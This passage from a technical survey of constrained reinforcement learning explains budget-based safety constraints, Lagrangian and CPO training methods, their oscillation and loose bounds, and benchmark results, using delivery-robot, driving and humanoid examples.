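Dividing by the discount factor rescales the remainder for the next step, where each unit of cost adds less to the discounted total. Wachi and colleagues prove that this total stays within $d$ exactly when every step satisfies $c(s_t,a_t)\le\eta_t$, because costs are never negative and so a remainder that falls below zero stays there.

Here are four steps with $d=2$ and $\gamma_c=0.9$:

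| Step | Remaining budget | Cost | Left after the step | Budget for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.5 | 1.500 | 1.667 |
| 1 | 1.667 | 0.8 | 0.867 | 0.963 |
| 2 | 0.963 | 0.0 | 0.963 | 1.070 |
| 3 | 1.070 | 1.0 | 0.070 | 0.078 |

The discounted total is $0.5+0.72+0+0.729=1.949$, just under the limit of 2. A cost of 1 at step 2 would have broken the limit, since only 0.963 remained. The same cost is acceptable one step later because the unspent budget has grown by a ninth.

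This growth can make the constraint ineffective. If each step has a cost of at most 1, the discounted cost of everything still to come is at most $1/(1-\gamma_c)$, or 100 for $\gamma_c=0.99$. A robot with a discounted budget of 25 reaches a remaining budget of 100 after 138 steps without incurring any cost, and from then on nothing it does in the rest of the episode can exceed the budget. Without a discount, the update only subtracts each step's cost, so the remaining budget never grows.

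A policy must observe its remaining budget to make use of it. In the left-and-right task, a memoryless policy either risks breaking an almost-sure limit or earns nothing. Knowing the time step is not enough either. Suppose an agent makes two decisions under an almost-sure limit of 1 on total cost. The first costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. For the second, it can take an action with a cost of 1 and a reward of $x$, or do nothing. A policy that doesn't know the first cost must always do nothing at the second step, since the total might otherwise reach 2. A policy that knows this cost can take the action when the first step cost 0, and earns $x/2$ on average, so the gap grows without bound as $x$ increases. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) proves that policies which ignore the cost history can be arbitrarily worse than the best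 one, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

The remedy is to treat the pair $(s,\eta)$ as the state. For 0/1 costs, Castellano and colleagues prove that the enlarged problem is equivalent to the original one and that policies depending only on the current pair suffice. Their proof uses the zero-budget equivalence to express "never overspend" as a constraint on an expected total, with a 0/1 cost for overspending and a budget of zero. Memoryless policies suffice for constraints of this kind.

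Sauté RL, the method of Aivar Sootla and co-authors that OmniSafe includes, turns the enlarged problem into ordinary reinforcement learning by reshaping the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,\eta,a)=\begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } \eta\ge 0\\ -n & \text{if } \eta<0\end{cases}$$

where $n$ is a large number. An agent that has overspent loses its reward and receives a penalty at every later step, so any standard algorithm that maximizes $\tilde r$ learns to avoid overspending. In theory $n$ is infinite. With a finite $n$, the guarantee weakens to a price. If one penalized step would follow, an agent with $n=100$ gains by taking an action that earns 1 extra unit of reward and has less than a 1% chance of overspending. Wachi and colleagues accordingly list Sauté RL among the methods whose guarantee applies after training has converged, and not during it.

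### The smallest budget that suffices

Checking that the next step stays within the budget doesn't ensure that the one after it will. Suppose the delivery robot is at a junction with one unit of budget left. Straight ahead are two doorways, and the robot can't turn back between them. Someone may step out of either doorway, which would cost one unit each time. A detour avoids both. Passing the first doorway can't exceed the budget, but it may leave the robot in front of the second with no budget left.

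Castellano and colleagues solve this by computing the smallest budget $k_*(s,a)$ with which an action is safe, given the best choices afterwards. It satisfies the recursion

$$k_*(s,a)=\max_{s'\,\text{possible}}\Big[\mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k_*(s',a')\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}_d$ is 1 if damage can occur on the way to $s'$ and 0 if it cannot. The maximum assumes the worst possible next state, and the minimum assumes the best action there. The computation starts with $k=0$ everywhere and applies the recursion until nothing changes. In the corridor, the first pass gives each doorway a value of 1. The second pass raises the first doorway to 2, because the other still lies ahead, and the third pass changes nothing. The detour stays at 0. The robot may therefore go straight on with two units left and must take the detour with fewer. The policies that meet the constraint are exactly those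 that never take an action with $k_*(s,a)$ above the remaining budget.

Probabilities play no part in the recursion beyond the distinction between possible and impossible. A person who steps out once in a million passes counts the same as one who steps out every other time. This makes $k_*$ cheap to learn when every possible event is fairly common. Castellano and colleagues assume a simulator that can sample any state and action, and show that

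$$\frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{2|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|}{\delta}$$

samples of each pair are enough with probability $1-\delta$, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\mu$ is the probability of the rarest possible transition. For 1,000 states, 4 actions, $\mu=0.01$ and 95% confidence, that is about 1,900 samples per pair. For an event with a probability of one in a million it is about 19 million. The estimate of $k_*$ does not need to be accurate in the usual sense, because the learner only has to see each kind of transition once, but a disaster missing from the samples is missing from $k_*$ as well.

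### Which formulations contain which

Wachi and colleagues organize such conversions into three theorems. One form of constraint can be transformed into another if, for every constraint of the first form, some constraint of the second form is met by exactly the same policies. It is a conservative approximation if the compliant policies are only some of the original ones. The results and the steps behind them come to this:

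| Original constraint | Rewritten as | Relation | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected visits to unsafe states | Budget on expected total cost | Same policies | Unchanged |
| Budget on expected total cost | Limit on the average cost of each step | Same policies | Average remaining budget at that step |
| Almost-sure limit on total cost | Per-step limit with probability one | Same policies | Remaining budget on that run |
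| Fixed per-step limit | Time-varying per-step limit | Same policies | The same constant |
| Chance constraint | Budget on expected unsafe steps, undiscounted | Fewer policies | The probability cap |

They conclude that two per-step forms are the most general. Limits on the average cost of each step include expected budgets as a special case, and time-varying limits that hold with probability one include the almost-sure constraints. They also consider algorithms for these two forms promising because per-step constraints are easier to handle than cumulative ones.

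In the conversion of the expected budget, the threshold at step $t$ is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_t]$, the average budget that the policy has left by then, so the limits depend on the policy. The theorem holds only with this dependence, because no fixed set of limits is equivalent to the budget in general. Suppose there are two steps and an undiscounted budget of 1. One policy has a cost of 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, and another does the reverse. Both meet the budget, so fixed limits would have to be at least 1 at each step. They would then also admit a policy that has a cost of 1 at both steps, for a total of 2. Computing the threshold for a policy takes the same knowledge of expected costs as checking the original budget.

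For the almost-sure limit, the agent can calculate the threshold from the costs it has already incurred in the current run, so a program can check it at each step. The threshold for an expected-cost budget depends on the policy, because it uses the average remaining budget over all the episodes the agent might have had, which a robot at step 400 cannot observe.

### Limits that hold at every moment, and what they cost to compute

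A limit on the final total can miss trouble on the way if costs can be negative. A car with a 50-litre tank that needs 60 litres to reach a filling station and would take on 30 there has a net consumption of 30 litres, which is within the limit, but it stops before it arrives. McMahan and Zhu therefore study anytime constraints, which require the running total to stay within the budget $B$ after every step, with probability one:

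$$\Pr_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{k}c_t\le B\ \text{ for every } k\Big]=1$$

With nonnegative costs and no discount, this is the same as the almost-sure limit on total cost. They prove that the best policy can depend on only the state, the time and the total cost so far, and doesn't need randomness. Under an expected budget, the best policy often does need it.

This guarantee makes the best plan harder to compute. Suppose a robot passes three shortcuts and has a budget of 10. The first shortcut has a cost of 6 and a reward of 30, and each of the others has a cost of 5 and a reward of 20. Under an expected budget, the robot can rank the shortcuts by reward per unit of cost. It always takes the first and uses the remaining 4 units of budget to take one of the others with probability 0.8. It earns 46 on average, but 80% of its episodes have a cost of 11. Under the anytime constraint, this ranking no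 longer gives the best plan, which is to skip the first shortcut and take the other two, earning 40 at a cost of exactly 10.

Ranking fails under the strict limit because the top-ranked actions can leave part of the limit unused when another combination would use it better. The task is the knapsack problem of choosing which items to pack in a bag of limited capacity. McMahan and Zhu use this to prove that planning under an anytime constraint is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and fixed whole-number costs. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

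With two constraints, even finding a policy that complies is NP-hard. Suppose a robot must lift a series of loads, each with its left or right arm, and the total weight each arm lifts can't exceed half the weight of all the loads. The robot can comply only if the loads split into two groups of equal weight, and deciding whether a list of numbers can be split this way is a classic NP-complete problem. Accepting a nearly optimal reward doesn't make the problem easier, because the policy must still comply.

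These are worst cases, and the delivery robot is not one of them. Its cost at each step is 0 or 1 and its budget is 25, so the total so far has only 26 allowed values, and adding it to the state makes the problem at most 26 times larger. The size of the enlarged problem depends on how many different totals the agent can face. McMahan and Zhu show that planning takes polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and the costs can be written with few digits. Finely graded costs can produce many more totals. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute on a random knapsack task of only 15 steps.

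Rounding each running total down to a coarse grid helps there, because it merges many totals into one. The method then finds a policy that earns at least the optimal reward but may overspend by a chosen fraction. With an allowed overspend of 10%, it solved tasks of 100 steps in about 2 seconds. To rule out overspending, the designer can run the same method with a slightly smaller budget, but the reward may then fall sharply. In the shortcut example, reducing the budget from 10 to 9.9 cuts the best reward from 40 to 30 under the strict limit, but only from 46 to 45.6 under the expected budget. For the same reason, training under an expected budget and shrinking it until no episode overspends can give a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

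### Giving each step a share of what is left

The per-step check $c(s_t,a_t)\le\eta_t$ lets an agent spend its whole remaining budget at once. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left. If $R_t$ is what remains of the budget at step $t$ of an episode of $T$ steps, the limit on the next action is

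$$\tau_t=\frac{R_t}{T-t}\times g_t$$

where $g_t$, between 0 and 1, shrinks in dense or fast-changing traffic. (A tiny constant in the denominator avoids division by zero.) If the policy proposes an action with a higher cost, a safety filter replaces it.

An agent that spends at most an equal share, $1/(T-t)$, of its remaining budget at each step can never overspend. The paper's theorem guarantees less, because it only bounds the total cost by the sum of the thresholds, and that sum can exceed the budget. Thresholds rise when the agent saves, so in an episode of 1,000 steps with no cost and $g_t=1$, they add up to about 7.5 times the budget.

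The rule works better for graded costs than for 0/1 costs. The delivery robot's limit begins at $25/1000=0.025$, which blocks every step with a cost of 1. If the robot keeps its distance for 975 steps, it has 25 units left for 25 steps, so the limit reaches 1 and the robot may crowd people until the episode ends.

In tests on four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of changing traffic, the filter reduced the average collision rate from 8.22% to 0.69%. The policy in both cases was a deep Q-network, a standard method that learns the value of each action. The filter was compared only with this unfiltered policy. A filter with a fixed threshold might have done as well, so the tests do not show how much of the improvement comes from the budget. In the paper's main comparison of safety measures, the smallest distance to other vehicles was also shorter with the filter in all four tasks,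 for example 19.8 instead of 25.4 when merging. The paper takes this as evidence that the filter is less conservative.

The guarantee also assumes that every state has an action within the limit. The rule looks only one step ahead, so it does not prevent the agent from entering states without such an action, whereas the minimal-budget recursion would.

### Tracking a budget when outcomes are random

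Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, look further ahead while keeping the constraint as a budget on expected cost. Their agent learns offline, from a fixed record of past behaviour, without trying actions itself. Their method, BCRL, first learns $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then allows only actions with $Q_C^*(s,a)$ within the current budget, and learns to earn reward using those actions. Because $Q_C^*$ does not depend on the policy being trained, the method needs no Lagrange multiplier.

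Subtracting each cost from the budget works for this purpose when nothing is random, but can fail otherwise. Suppose the budget is 5, and an action with zero cost leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest expected future cost is 0 or to one where it is 8. The lowest expected total cost is 4, so the action is allowed. In the second state the agent still has a budget of 5, but every action has an expected total cost of at least 8, so none is allowed.

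Brahmanage and Kumar therefore keep track of the slack, which is the amount by which the budget exceeds the lowest achievable cost. If $V_C^*(s')$ is that lowest cost from the next state, the new budget is

$$\eta'=V_C^*(s')+\frac{\eta-Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma_c}$$

In the example, the slack is 1, so the budget becomes 1 in the good state and 9 in the bad one, which still averages 5. The agent always has an allowed action, and the expected total cost stays within the original budget. However, an unlucky episode gets a budget of 9, so the original budget is guaranteed to hold on average but not in every run.

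The rule prevents some reckless plans that an expected budget permits. In Chow and Pavone's lottery, the probability of bankruptcy is limited to 0.3 and can be as low as 0.185, which leaves a slack of 0.115. After a win, saving leads to bankruptcy with probability 0.05, so adding the slack gives a new limit of 0.165, and the winner cannot squander the money. After a loss, the limit is 0.315, which also rules out squandering. The resulting plan is to save in both cases, which yields a satisfaction of 12, compared with 17.75 for the best plan under the plain expected limit. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their constraint can be stricter than the original when outcomes are random. In a small grid world where they could compute the optimal policy, BCRL stayed within budget and gave up only a little reward.

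They also compared it with four earlier methods that can adapt to different budgets, on 38 tasks from a standard benchmark for offline safe reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the average reward and then the average cost, scaled so that a cost above 1 exceeds the limit:

| Method | Safety Gym (21 tasks) | Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
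| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| LSPC | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 |
| CCAC | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 |

Only BCRL and CAPS stayed under the limit on average in all three groups, and BCRL earned clearly more reward than CAPS only in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. For MetaDrive, which is deterministic, the researchers used exact subtraction instead of the slack rule. Results also varied widely around the averages. On one Safety Gym task, BCRL's mean cost was 0.79 with a spread of ±2.10.

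The last test used records of real ship movements in the Singapore Strait, which is too busy for learning by trial and error. BCRL completed 88% of its voyages, compared with 73% for CAPS, but it came into close quarters with other ships slightly more often, at a rate of 0.26 compared with 0.23. The rate for the human crews in the data was 0.30.

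## Training under a budget on expected total cost

A budget on expected total cost controls the cost of single episodes poorly, but it is easier to train under than most alternatives, mainly because cost can be treated mathematically just like reward.

### The same arithmetic as reward

The objective and the constraint are both expected discounted sums, so any method that can estimate a policy's expected reward can also estimate its expected cost.

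For a small task with known transition probabilities, a linear program finds the best policy exactly. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. If reward and cost share a discount factor, both totals are weighted sums of these visit counts, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d$$

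$$\text{and}\quad\sum_a x(s,a)=\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution over starting states. The last condition balances the visits: an agent can only be in a state because it started there or arrived from another one. The policy then takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$.

This policy needs no memory, but it may have to choose at random. Suppose the delivery robot picks one of two routes at the start of each episode. The short route passes the canteen and has a reward of 10 and a mean cost of 40. The long route has a reward of 6 and a mean cost of 10. With a budget of 25, the robot earns 6 if it always takes the long route. If it chooses between the routes by tossing a fair coin, its mean cost is exactly 25 and its mean reward is 8, the highest possible within the budget. Kushwaha and colleagues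 connect randomized policies with several constraints, but in this example a single constraint is enough to make randomizing necessary.

With a single budget, some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state, and only between two actions. This is because a linear program has an optimal solution with no more nonzero variables than constraints. Here there is one constraint per state plus the budget, and each visited state needs at least one nonzero variable, which leaves at most one for a second action in some state.

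Linear programming does not scale to most practical tasks. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that it is unclear how to extend the method to unknown transition probabilities or to large or continuous state spaces. Algorithms for those tasks usually subtract a weighted cost from the reward instead.

### A price on cost

The price is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, which combines the objective and the constraint in one function, the Lagrangian:

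$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, finding the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$. Let $g(\lambda)$ be the maximum. It is at least the reward of the best policy within budget, because that policy has $J_c(\pi)-d\le 0$, so the penalty does not lower its Lagrangian value. The duality gap is the lowest value of $g$ minus the reward of the best policy within budget.

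In the two-route example, the Lagrangian is $10-15\lambda$ for the short route and $6+15\lambda$ for the long one. The larger of the two reaches its minimum of 8 at $\lambda=2/15\approx 0.133$, where they are equal. The coin-tossing robot also earns 8 on average, so the duality gap is zero. If the robot always had to take the same route, the highest reward within the budget would be 6, and the gap would be 2.

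*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs in general, even though the problem is not convex in the policy. The result requires that the policy can choose any distribution over actions and that some policy is strictly within the budget (Slater's condition). For neural networks, it holds approximately if the network can represent enough policies. The result also assumes a single, fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the gap is positive when a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range, and zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

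Training with the right fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ does not guarantee that a policy meets the budget, although *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than the ordinary kind, apart from the relatively simple task of finding that weight. At $\lambda=2/15$, both routes have the same penalized reward of about 4.67, and so does every mixture of them. An agent trained with that weight could therefore always take the short route and have a mean cost of 40.

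### The Lagrangian method and its oscillation

The Lagrangian method adjusts the price during training. The algorithm runs the current policy for some episodes, improves it on the penalized reward $r-\lambda c$, and compares the measured mean cost $\hat J_c$ with the budget. It then updates the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha(\hat J_c-d)\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast the price reacts. Here are the first six updates in the two-route example, with $\alpha=0.004$ and a robot that always takes the better route at the current price:

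| Update | Price before | Route | Mean cost | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | Short | 40 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.06 | Short | 40 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.12 | Short | 40 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.18 | Long | 10 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12 | Short | 40 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.18 | Long | 10 | 0.12 |

The Lagrange multiplier then alternates between 0.12 and 0.18 forever. The mean cost averaged over updates 4 and 5, or over any later pair of consecutive updates, is exactly 25, but every second policy has a mean cost of 40.

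A neural network changes its behaviour gradually, and this delay makes the Lagrange multiplier swing more slowly and widely. If each update can change the probability of the short route by only 10 percentage points, the multiplier keeps rising while the policy adjusts. It reaches 0.30, more than twice the value at which the routes are equally good. The mean cost then swings between 10 and 40 in a cycle of 20 updates, nine of which are over budget.

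*SGPC* describes the same mechanism in deep reinforcement learning. Once the policy is within budget, the penalty weight falls, the reward term dominates, and training pushes the policy back over the limit. The paper suggests that errors in estimating future reward also contribute, because the network that makes these estimates is trained mostly on policies that are over budget or near the limit and can be unreliable once the policy is within budget.

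Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the oscillation as a control problem. A PID controller, the standard device for holding a temperature or a speed at a set value, reacts to the current error, to the accumulated error and to the error's rate of change. With $e_k=\hat J_c-d$ as the error after update $k$, the price becomes

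$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{i\le k}e_i+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\Big)$$

The usual update uses only the integral term, which is slow because it has to undo what it has accumulated before it can change direction. In the gradual version of the example, keeping $K_I=0.004$ and adding a proportional term with $K_P=0.01$ damps the oscillation. The multiplier passes the balancing point after one update instead of three. The mean cost falls to 19 once and then stays between 22 and 28, although it is still over budget at one update in four. The derivative term can raise the multiplier while the cost is rising but still under budget.

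Stooke and colleagues reported less sensitivity to tuning, and added a method to make the controller insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost. *SGPC* leaves the Lagrange multiplier update alone and changes how the policy learns. When the learned cost estimate for an action is over budget, the algorithm tries small random changes to the action and picks one that has a lower predicted cost and stays close to the original. It then trains the policy towards that action. In the paper's tests, this substantially reduced violations and swings in cost, with similar or better reward.

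None of these refinements makes the intermediate policies safe. Chow and colleagues note that the Lagrangian method is safe only asymptotically, with little assurance that the policy at any given iteration is safe.

### Constrained policy optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), known as CPO, aims to keep every policy close to the budget by solving a small constrained problem at each update. It relies on the cost advantage $A_c^\pi(s,a)$, which is the extra expected future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. The reward advantage $A^\pi$ has the same definition with reward in place of cost. In the form that *TRC* (2023) gives, with this report's budget $d$, the new policy $\pi'$ solves

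$$\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^\pi(s,a)\big]\le d$$

$$\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')[s]\big]\le\delta$$

The states come from $d^\pi$, the distribution of states that the old policy visits, because only the old policy has produced data. The predicted cost is accurate only if the new policy visits similar states. The last condition, the trust region, therefore limits how far the new policy can move from the old one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities. The theory behind CPO uses a penalty on this divergence instead, but for discount factors close to 1 the penalty is so large that training would make very little progress.

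Solving this problem exactly is impractical for a network with so many parameters, so the algorithm uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence. In suitable coordinates, the trust region is a ball of radius $\sqrt{2\delta}$, which is about 0.141 for the common setting $\delta=0.01$.

Suppose the policy's mean cost is 22, the budget is 25, and the step that is best for reward raises the cost by 40 per unit of distance. A full step, to the edge of the trust region, would raise the predicted cost to 27.7, so CPO turns or shortens the step until the prediction is 25. If the mean cost is instead 35 and can fall by at most 40 per unit of distance, even a full step would only lower it to 29.3, so no allowed step meets the budget. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the cost as fast as the trust region permits. A second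 recovery step at the same rate would bring the predicted cost to 23.7.

The approximations can be wrong in either case, so *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which uses a similar update for a different constraint, follows each step with a backtracking line search that shortens the step until the estimates satisfy the constraint.

CPO comes with a bound on how far one update can exceed the budget:

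$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. For $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_c=1$, the second term is

$$\frac{0.1414\times0.99\times1}{0.0001}\approx1{,}400$$

against a budget of 25. The delivery robot's cost is at most 1 per step, so its discounted total cannot exceed 100 under any policy, and the bound rules out nothing. At $\gamma=0.9$ the term is about 13, and at $\gamma=0.999$ it is about 141,000.

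To bring the term down to 1 at $\gamma=0.99$, the trust region would have to shrink to about $5\times10^{-9}$, which would make each step about 1,400 times shorter. A smaller $\epsilon_c$ would also reduce the term, and $\epsilon_c$ shrinks if the new policy stays close to the old one in every state. But the trust region limits only the average divergence, so the policy may still change a lot in a few states.

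*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), an extension of CPO, has a bound that depends on the discount factor in the same way. The paper adds that its bounds, like CPO's, leave out the error from estimating advantages and costs from sampled episodes. The guarantee is thus too loose to be useful at typical settings and does not fully describe the algorithm that people run.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

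Researchers have mostly compared these algorithms on Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019. Its simulated robots move through a cluttered area to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Most tasks have a cost of 1 for each step in which the robot touches or enters something it should avoid. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the usual cost limit is 25. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) called Safety Gym one of the most popular public benchmarks in the field and listed a variant with more robots and tasks, Bullet Safety Gym.

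The first comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. Ray and colleagues found that algorithms without a constraint earned the most reward but incurred high costs, while Lagrangian methods brought the cost close to the limit. CPO often failed to meet the limit, and they attributed this to approximation errors. A year later, Stooke and colleagues claimed the best results on the same benchmark for their PID method.

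*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, is the successor to Safety Gym and aims to unify the field's benchmarks. It includes multi-agent tasks and tasks with camera images as input. Many recent papers, including *SGPC*, report results on it. Papers that use either suite usually report the mean cost per episode, the quantity that the budget limits.

### What regret and violation bounds promise

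Theorists study how much reward an agent loses, and how far it exceeds its budget, while it is still learning. Over $K$ episodes with policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, the reward regret is the total shortfall in reward relative to the best policy that stays within the budget. If this regret grows no faster than $\sqrt K$, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. Papers measure how far the agent exceeds its budget in three ways, which give very different guarantees.

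The weakest measure adds up the differences between each policy's expected cost and the budget, including negative ones:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)$$

Summing the signed differences between expected cost and budget lets a policy under budget offset one over budget, so a bound on the sum may mean little. For the two-route robot, each price update adds $\alpha$ times the difference, so the sum always equals the current price divided by $\alpha$. The sum stays at 30 or 45 however long training lasts, even though every second policy is 15 over budget.

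Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, prove a bound of this kind that does not grow with $K$, and a reward regret of order $\sqrt K$. Before each episode, their algorithm draws a model of the environment at random, with probability set by how likely the model is given the data so far. It finds the best policy for that model under the current penalty per unit of cost, then updates the penalty using a slightly lower budget, with the reduction shrinking over the episodes. Earlier algorithms either let violations grow like $\sqrt K$ or needed a safe policy to start from. This one requires only knowing that some policy has an expected cost of at most $c_0$, a number below the budget.

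The bound on the total excess cost can still be very large. For a toy task with 20 states, 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps, a budget of 5 and $c_0=4$, the constant is roughly 10 million, ignoring logarithms and unstated factors. An agent that incurred the maximum cost of 10 in every episode would take 2 million episodes to exceed the budget by that much in total. The bound also holds only on average over the possible environments.

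A stricter measure counts only the overspending:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)$$

This sum counts only the amounts by which policies exceed the budget, so safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones. For the alternating robot, it reaches about 7,500 after 1,000 updates and keeps growing. A bound on the sum limits how many policies can be far over budget. If the sum is at most 1,000 after 10,000 episodes, at most 100 policies exceeded the budget by 10 or more.

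The strictest guarantee requires $J_c(\pi_k)\le d$ for every policy the agent executes, usually with high probability over the whole of learning. Kitamura and co-authors proved a guarantee of this kind in 2025 for environments with a linear structure, with a reward regret of order $\sqrt K$. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves one for agents with several objectives. The algorithm in that paper estimates reward optimistically, to encourage exploration, and cost pessimistically, so that it executes only policies that would meet the budget even if costs were at the high end of what the data allow.

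An agent that knows nothing cannot avoid all violations, because its first action might already be over budget. Li and colleagues therefore assume a known policy that is strictly within the budget, such as a cautious rule-based controller for a car. If the policy's costs are unknown, the algorithm can estimate them and still avoid all violations. If the agent has to find such a policy, the algorithm guarantees only that the total violation stays below a constant.

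Even a guarantee that covers every policy limits only each policy's expected total cost, so a single episode can still exceed the budget. The delivery robot could satisfy all three kinds of guarantee throughout training and still crash in 2.5% of its episodes, which a budget of 25 allows.

### Keeping every policy within budget

Several methods try to bring the strictest guarantee to tasks with large state spaces. Chow and colleagues (2018) turn the budget $d$ into a condition on each state. Their method gives every state $s$ an allowance $L(s)$ for future cost, and the starting state's allowance is at most $d$. A policy complies if, in each state, its expected immediate cost plus the expected allowance of the next state is at most $L(s)$. Applying this condition step by step from the start shows that the policy's expected total cost stays within $d$.

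A function with this property is a Lyapunov function, a tool that control engineers use to prove that systems are stable. The expected future cost of a known safe policy is one valid choice, and the method then adds the unused budget as extra allowance. The resulting policies always stay within budget if the calculations are exact, but the proof that they include an optimal policy requires the known policy to be close to an optimal one already.

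#### Robust safe gradient flow

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* develops a method that works directly on the policy's parameters $\theta$. Let $V_0$ be the negative of the expected reward and $V_1$ the expected total cost minus the budget. The method changes the parameters by $h\,\xi$, where $h$ is a step size and $\xi$ solves

$$\min_\xi\;\tfrac12\|\xi+\nabla V_0\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\alpha V_1+\nabla V_1^{\top}\xi+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le0$$

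The direction is thus as close as possible to the one that improves reward fastest, subject to a limit on how quickly cost may approach the budget. With exact gradients and small enough steps, each update satisfies

$$V_1(\theta_{t+1})\le(1-\alpha h)\,V_1(\theta_t)$$

For $\alpha h=0.1$ and a budget of 25, a policy with a mean cost of 20 may rise to at most 20.5 after one update and 20.95 after two. A policy that starts at 35 must fall to 34 or lower after one update, and its excess over the budget must at least halve within seven. The term with $\beta$ accounts for the curvature of the cost function, which CPO's straight-line prediction ignores.

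In practice the agent has to estimate costs and gradients from sampled episodes, and the estimates may be biased. The paper proves that, with high probability, a policy that starts within budget exceeds it during training by at most a margin made up of the bias and a sampling error. The sampling error shrinks to zero as the number of episodes per update grows. Tightening the budget by this margin keeps the policy within the original budget with high probability.

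The paper's condition is difficult to meet because it requires so many episodes. For the delivery robot, with an undiscounted cost of up to 1,000 per episode, a sampling error of 1 and a 95% guarantee over 1,000 updates, it requires more than 20 million episodes per update.

The method also handles chance constraints without converting them to a budget on the expected number of violations. It assigns each episode 1 if the agent ever left the safe region and 0 otherwise, and the gradient formula works for any such function of a whole episode.

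In the experiments, however, this version tended to stall learning, possibly because a single number per episode carries little information. The researchers returned to a cumulative cost, smoothed so that the policy also benefits from staying away from the edge of the safe region. They found that discounting this cost improved performance, and they give a formula for how much discounting weakens the implied cap on violations. With episodes of 500 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, the factor is about 30, so a nominal cap of 1% guarantees only a cap of 30%.

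They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation to walk, squat and crawl, with limits such as a hip height of at least 0.4 metres when squatting. They estimated gradients with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. In all three tasks, the method violated the limits much less often than plain PPO. For squatting, it was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than a Lagrangian version of PPO, with very similar reward. Plain PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, but the right penalty varied greatly from task to task.

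They also trained a small Crazyflie drone to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it. Its return was comparable to that of PPO with safety penalties, and its violation rate stayed low throughout training. Both robots learned entirely in simulation and then ran their policies on real hardware. The hardware tests therefore assess the final policies, and the guarantee about training protected only simulated robots.

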